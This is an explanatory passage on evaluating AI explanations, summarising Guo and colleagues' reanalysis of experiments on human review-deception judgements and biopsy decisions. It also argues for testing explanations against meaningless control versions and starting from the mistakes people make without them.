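Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The table gives the gain in accuracy compared with people who saw no explanations.

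| Explanation | Gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME heatmap | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Heatmap of random words | 7 | 3 to 10 |

People are poor at spotting deceptive reviews. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the value of the information in the text, so they had a lot of room to improve. In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and their effects ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one. Guo and colleagues argue that an analysis beforehand would have predicted this.

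Highlighting random words explains nothing about the model, but it improved accuracy by nearly as much as LIME did, and the intervals overlap. The benefit must have come from something other than the choice of words, perhaps from making people read more carefully. Trials of a new explanation therefore need to compare it with a meaningless version as well as with the prediction alone. Nguyen and colleagues' object-marking heatmap served a similar purpose, and people who used it did about as well as people who used GradCAM.

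Guo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of explanation on medical data about whether to order a biopsy. On their own, similar cases carried more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP scores, but all three carried far less than the patient's full record. None added much to a simulated doctor's decisions, which the researchers generated by applying fixed rules to radiology reports. The comparison measures the information available in the displays, not how much real doctors would learn from them.

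Their advice is to test people without explanations first, then choose the explanation that best addresses the mistakes they make. For the house model, the assessor's office could have analysts review past valuations whose sale prices are known. If the analysts mostly miss errors caused by misrecorded floor areas, a feature score beside the recorded area might help. If they mostly miss errors in neighbourhoods where the model does badly, similar sales with their actual and predicted prices would be a better choice.
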